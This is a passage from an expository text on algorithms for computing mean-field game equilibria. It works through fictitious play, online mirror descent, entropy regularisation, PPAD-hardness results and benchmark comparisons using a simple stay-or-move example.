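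Most games with finitely many states and actions have the same problem. Repeated best response is rarely a contraction because there are only finitely many deterministic policies, so as the population changes gradually, the best response stays the same for a while and then jumps. Magnino, Shen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Bench-MFG* that it is not a contraction in any interesting game of this kind. In their one contractive example, changing state costs so much that players always stay where they are. The stay-or-move game would behave like this if moving cost 1.2 instead of 0.2.

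### Responding to the average

Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, replaces the latest population with the average of all past ones. In the stay-or-move game, starting from p = 0, it goes as follows:

| Average share moving so far | Cost of staying | Cost of moving | Best response | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | move | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | stay | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.53 | move | 1/2 |
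| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | stay | 2/5 |
| 2/5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | either | 1/3 or 1/2 |

The average reaches the equilibrium of 2/5 and then leaves it, because players are indifferent at that point and have no reason to keep the average there. But the nth response has a weight of only 1/n, so the swings shrink, and after 100 rounds the average is within 0.01 of the equilibrium. If each response had a weight of 0.1 instead, the average would keep moving between about 0.36 and 0.46. The responses never settle, since in every round either everyone moves or everyone stays, so the computation uses the average as its result.

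In a game with several periods, one has to average the state-action flows instead of the policies, as in the existence proof for discrete time. Suppose 90% of players reach a certain state in one round and all move on, while in the next round 10% reach it and all stay. The policy recovered from the averaged flow moves on from that state with probability 0.9, because over the two rounds nine out of ten players who reached it moved on. Guo and Laurière point out that if the transitions depend on the population, this policy may not reproduce the averaged flow.

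The standard convergence result requires Lasry–Lions monotone costs and transitions that do not depend on the population. In an idealised version where the average changes continuously, exploitability falls in proportion to 1/t. Monotonicity helps because the cost of an action rises when too many players choose it, so the next response reduces the excess, whereas it would add to the excess if players preferred crowds.

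Fictitious play also has a simple interpretation in potential games. The potential of the stay-or-move game is

Φ(p) = ½(1 − p)² + ½p² + 0.2p,

which is smallest at p = 0.4. A best response minimises the linear approximation of Φ at the current average, and the averaging takes a step toward it. This is the Frank–Wolfe method of 1956 for minimising a function over a convex set.

### Online mirror descent

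Online mirror descent changes the policy gradually and never computes a best response. It starts from a policy that chooses all actions with equal probability, and repeats four steps:

1. Compute the flow that the current policy generates.
2. For each time, state and action, compute the cost Q of taking that action and then following the current policy against this flow.
3. Add Q to a running total S for that time, state and action.
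4. Choose each action with probability proportional to exp(−ηS), where η is the step size.

In the stay-or-move game with step size η = 1, the share of movers goes from 0.5 to 0.450, 0.425 and 0.413, so the error roughly halves each time. With η = 10, it goes from 0.5 to 0.12 and then 0.97, because each correction overshoots. Multiplying all the costs by ten has the same effect as multiplying η by ten, so a step size that works in one game may fail in another with higher costs.

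Proofs that the policy itself converges, rather than an average of past policies, originally needed strict monotonicity. Without it, the policy can fail to converge. In rock-paper-scissors, if slightly too many players choose rock, the population shifts toward paper, then scissors, then rock again, and with finite steps it slowly spirals away from the equilibrium of one third each. *Last Iterate Convergence in Monotone Mean Field Games* (Isobe, Abe and Ariu, 2024) proves that the policy converges under non-strict monotonicity when the method is modified with a form of regularisation.

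### Regularisation and its bias

Entropy regularisation adds to each decision the logarithmic penalty from the model of Gomes and colleagues, ε Σ_a π(a | x) ln π(a | x). The best response then has probabilities proportional to exp(−Q/ε), where Q now includes the later penalties, and it varies smoothly with the population. In the stay-or-move game the best response to p becomes

1/(1 + exp((2p − 0.8)/ε)),

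and its slope never exceeds 1/(2ε) in size. Repeated best response therefore converges for every ε above 0.5.

However, it converges to the equilibrium of the regularised game, not that of the original game. For ε = 0.5, this equilibrium is p ≈ 0.45, which has an exploitability of 0.045 in the original game. For ε = 0.1, the equilibrium of 0.417 given earlier has an exploitability of only 0.014, but repeated best response cycles again. Replacing only a small enough fraction of the population in each round stops the cycling. For games like this one, Guo and Laurière show that any fraction below one third works when ε = 0.1. If players prefer the more popular of two actions, this method doesn't work for every equilibrium. When ε is small, the even split is an equilibrium, but each round moves the population further from it, however small the fraction.

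Another way to remove the bias is to penalise players for departing from a reference policy instead of from equal probabilities. Each regularised game's solution becomes the reference for the next game. With ε = 0.5 and a starting reference of 0.5, the successive solutions are 0.450, 0.425 and 0.413, approaching 0.4. The work of Isobe and colleagues belongs to this family of proximal methods.

### When the model is unknown

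The methods so far use the transition probabilities and the cost function, while reinforcement learning estimates the value of actions from experience. Rawat (2026) compares the two approaches in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. The backward recursion needs the model and updates every state and action at once, while reinforcement learning updates only the states and actions that the learner visits. Reinforcement learning can therefore work with only a simulator, but it converges more slowly and its results depend heavily on the settings.

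In the taxi example, a driver in the suburb at time 1 who tries to move succeeds with probability 0.8. Her total cost is 6 if she succeeds and 10 if she fails, so her expected cost is 6.8. Suppose she doesn't know the probability. In Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, she keeps an estimate of the expected cost and moves it a fraction of the way toward the cost of each new attempt. If the estimate is 8 and the fraction is 0.1, a success lowers it to 7.8, and a failure after that raises it to 8.02. Over many attempts, with a shrinking fraction, the estimate approaches 6.8. She also has to keep trying actions that look bad, because otherwise she can't correct a wrong estimate.

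One can find an equilibrium by using a learning algorithm inside fictitious play. The algorithm trains against the average population, and the population then adopts the policy it has learned. This changes the average and makes the algorithm's estimates out of date, so it has to train again. Magnino and colleagues compare exact best responses with two algorithms that use neural networks. DQN (deep Q-network) estimates the cost of each action, and PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy directly in small steps. In a game where players want to stand near a bar on a beach but dislike crowds, all three versions ended with similar exploitability, though they differed before then. Magnino and colleagues regard this comparison as preliminary.

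Learning from records of past behaviour alone is harder, because the records contain costs only for the crowds that occurred. A new policy produces a different crowd, and a player who deviates from it may visit states that are rare in the data. Makkar and colleagues estimate a range of possible costs for each policy. They look for a policy whose exploitability is small even if its cost is at the top of its range and the deviations' costs are at the bottom of theirs. They prove that this works if the data cover the policy and suitable responses to it well enough. In their experiment on a road network, a learner that summarises the crowd by a short list of averages did better than learners that did not make full use of this structure. With enough data, it did almost as well as one that knew the true population distribution.

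### How hard can it be?

There is probably no method that is fast for every mean-field game. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, relate computing an equilibrium to PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general algorithm. The problem that defines the class is set in an enormous network of one-way links, where each point has at most one link in and one link out. Given one end of a path, the task is to find another end, which must exist but may be too far away to reach by following the path. A problem is PPAD-complete if it is in the class and a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every other problem in the class. Finding a Nash equilibrium between two players is PPAD-complete.

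Yardim and colleagues turn any two-player game into a two-period mean-field game. Half the population starts in the role of each player. In the first period, everyone chooses a strategy for their role and moves to a state that represents it. In the second, they receive that strategy's payoff against the other half's mixture of strategies. This payoff is a linear function of the population distribution. An equilibrium of the population is then an equilibrium of the two-player game, so finding one is PPAD-complete even when payoffs are linear and the population does not affect transitions.

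This linear result treats the required accuracy as part of the input, so an algorithm could still be fast when a rough answer is enough. For costs that may also contain products, quotients, minima and maxima of the shares, Yardim and colleagues prove that even reaching a fixed accuracy (a fixed exploitability divided by the number of states) is PPAD-complete.

Stationary equilibria have a further difficulty when transitions depend on the population, because even finding a distribution that a given policy leaves approximately unchanged is PPAD-complete. The proof encodes a computation as a population, where each intermediate result has its own state and the share of players in that state represents its value. If transitions don't depend on the population, the same task only requires solving a system of linear equations.

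These are worst cases, and monotonicity excludes them. For example, if the two players in the construction have exactly opposed interests, the costs of the mean-field game are Lasry–Lions monotone, and fast algorithms exist for both games. Aydın, Başar and Saldi (2026), in *Monotone Inclusion Approach to Weakly Monotone Discrete-Time Finite-Horizon Mean-Field Games*, give a method for all finite-horizon games with non-strictly monotone costs, provided that costs change at most proportionally with the distribution and transitions don't depend on it. The unknown is the state-action flow τ, and step k computes

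τ^{k+1} = Proj[ (1 − β_k)τ^k + β_k τ^0 − α_k c(τ^k) ].

Here c(τ^k) is the list of costs against the current population, and α_k and β_k shrink over time. Proj replaces its argument with the nearest flow that satisfies the forward recursion, and computing it takes polynomial time. The term β_k τ^0 pulls the flow back toward its starting point τ^0, which prevents the circling seen in rock-paper-scissors. If there are several equilibria, the method converges to the one nearest τ^0.

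After T steps, the method's error is at most of order 1/√T. Even with two periods, three states, two actions and costs that change at most one-for-one with the distribution, the bound is about 600/√T, which guarantees an error of at most 0.01 only after about 3.6 billion steps. Aydın and colleagues also show that the rate can't be improved for this method, using an example that is essentially the stay-or-move game without the charge for moving. For regularised games they report a faster rate, of order 1/T, from *Last-iterate Convergence in Regularized Graphon Mean Field Game* (Dong, Wang and Yu, 2024), but a regularised equilibrium has the bias described above.

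| Problem | Costs | Transitions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite horizon | Lasry–Lions monotone, Lipschitz | independent of the population | error of order 1/√T after T steps |
| Two periods | linear in the population | independent of the population | PPAD-complete if the accuracy is part of the problem |
| Two periods | Lipschitz | independent of the population | PPAD-complete for a fixed accuracy |
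| Stationary, strongly regularised | Lipschitz | change little with the population | fast convergence to a regularised equilibrium |
| Stationary distribution of a given policy | none needed | Lipschitz in the population | PPAD-complete for a fixed accuracy |

### Equilibrium as a minimisation problem

One can also look for an equilibrium by minimising a function that is zero exactly at equilibria. Guo and Laurière present such a formulation, called MF-OMO (mean-field occupation measure optimisation). Its unknowns are a state-action flow τ, a value function u and a number z_t(x, a) ≥ 0, which stands for the extra cost of taking action a in state x at time t. The function is the sum of three terms:

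- the squared error in the forward recursion for τ;
- the squared error in the backward recursion that links u and z;
- Σ_t Σ_x Σ_a τ_t(x, a) z_t(x, a), the total extra cost of the actions that players take.

When both recursions hold exactly, the last term is at least the exploitability, and the two are equal if u is the true value function.

This formulation requires neither monotonicity nor a unique equilibrium. But the function is generally not convex, so a method that moves downhill may stop at a point that is not an equilibrium. Guo and Laurière prove convergence only when costs and transitions are smooth and the starting point is close enough to an equilibrium. They also ran an experiment on a game where animals gather for safety, which has at least three equilibria. Between 65% and 75% of runs that started close to a chosen equilibrium converged to it, and nearly all the others found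 a different one. From starting points up to 20 times further away, the share that converged to the chosen equilibrium fell to between 25% and 45%.

For linear costs and fixed transitions, one can compute an equilibrium exactly by guessing which actions players use in each state and period, then solving a linear programme for each guess. In the stay-or-move game there are three guesses (only staying, only moving, or both), and the last gives p = 0.4. But with 10 states, 3 actions and 20 periods there are 7^200 guesses, or about 10^169, which is consistent with the hardness result for linear costs.

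### What the experiments show

Experimenters usually report exploitability because they can compute it without knowing the equilibrium. They run the backward recursion once against the flow of the final policy and compare the resulting cost with that policy's own cost. If they use a learning algorithm to find the best deviation instead, they may underestimate exploitability, because the algorithm may miss that deviation. Magnino and colleagues therefore use the model to compute exploitability, even for policies that PPO and DQN learned without the model. Exploitability is in the units of the game's costs, so 0.5 may be large in one game and negligible in another. Some papers divide it by its starting value.

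Guo and Laurière compare seven kinds of algorithm on a simulated concert room, a grid of 15 by 15 cells with walls. Players start in 20 cells and have 20 moves to approach two attractions at the bottom, while paying for crowding. Standing one row further from the attractions costs 2.67 per period. In some versions, players also take a random extra step half the time. The table gives the lowest exploitability after 1,000 updates:

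| Weight on crowding | Random steps | Best method | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | mirror descent, η = 0.1 | 0.0077 |
| 1 | yes | mirror descent, η = 0.1 | 0.00075 |
| 10 | no | fictitious play with softened responses | 0.53 |
| 10 | yes | fictitious play | 0.17 |

With the lower weight on crowding, repeated best response oscillated, and its exploitability stayed high. With the higher weight, mirror descent did badly at η = 0.1, as it did with large steps in the stay-or-move example. At η = 0.01 its exploitability was 0.66, close to that of the best method without random steps.

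In a test on a small road network with 50 drivers, 20 updates took about 120 seconds with a standard algorithm for the finite game and 0.076 seconds with mirror descent on the mean-field game. The time for mirror descent hardly changed with the number of drivers. The comparison did not control for the accuracy of the two results.

Magnino and colleagues tested eight algorithms on randomly generated stationary games. One of the algorithms, particle swarm optimisation, keeps a set of candidate policies and moves each toward the best ones found so far. The table shows average exploitability over ten games of each size, and the population affects both costs and transitions in all of them:

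| Method | 5 states, 5 actions | 25 states, 10 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated best response | 1.65 | 0.0002 |
| Fictitious play | 0.62 | 0.0003 |
| Online mirror descent | 2.31 | 1.47 |
| Particle swarm | 0.23 | 4.02 |

Mirror descent, the best method in half of the concert-room tests, is among the worst here, and Magnino and colleagues stress that it is very sensitive to its settings. Repeated best response does very well in the larger games. One likely reason is that the random influences from 25 states that make up the population's effect largely cancel out, so the best response hardly changes from round to round. In the small games, the error varies widely from game to game. For repeated best response, its standard deviation is 3.3, twice the average, so a few games account for most of the error.
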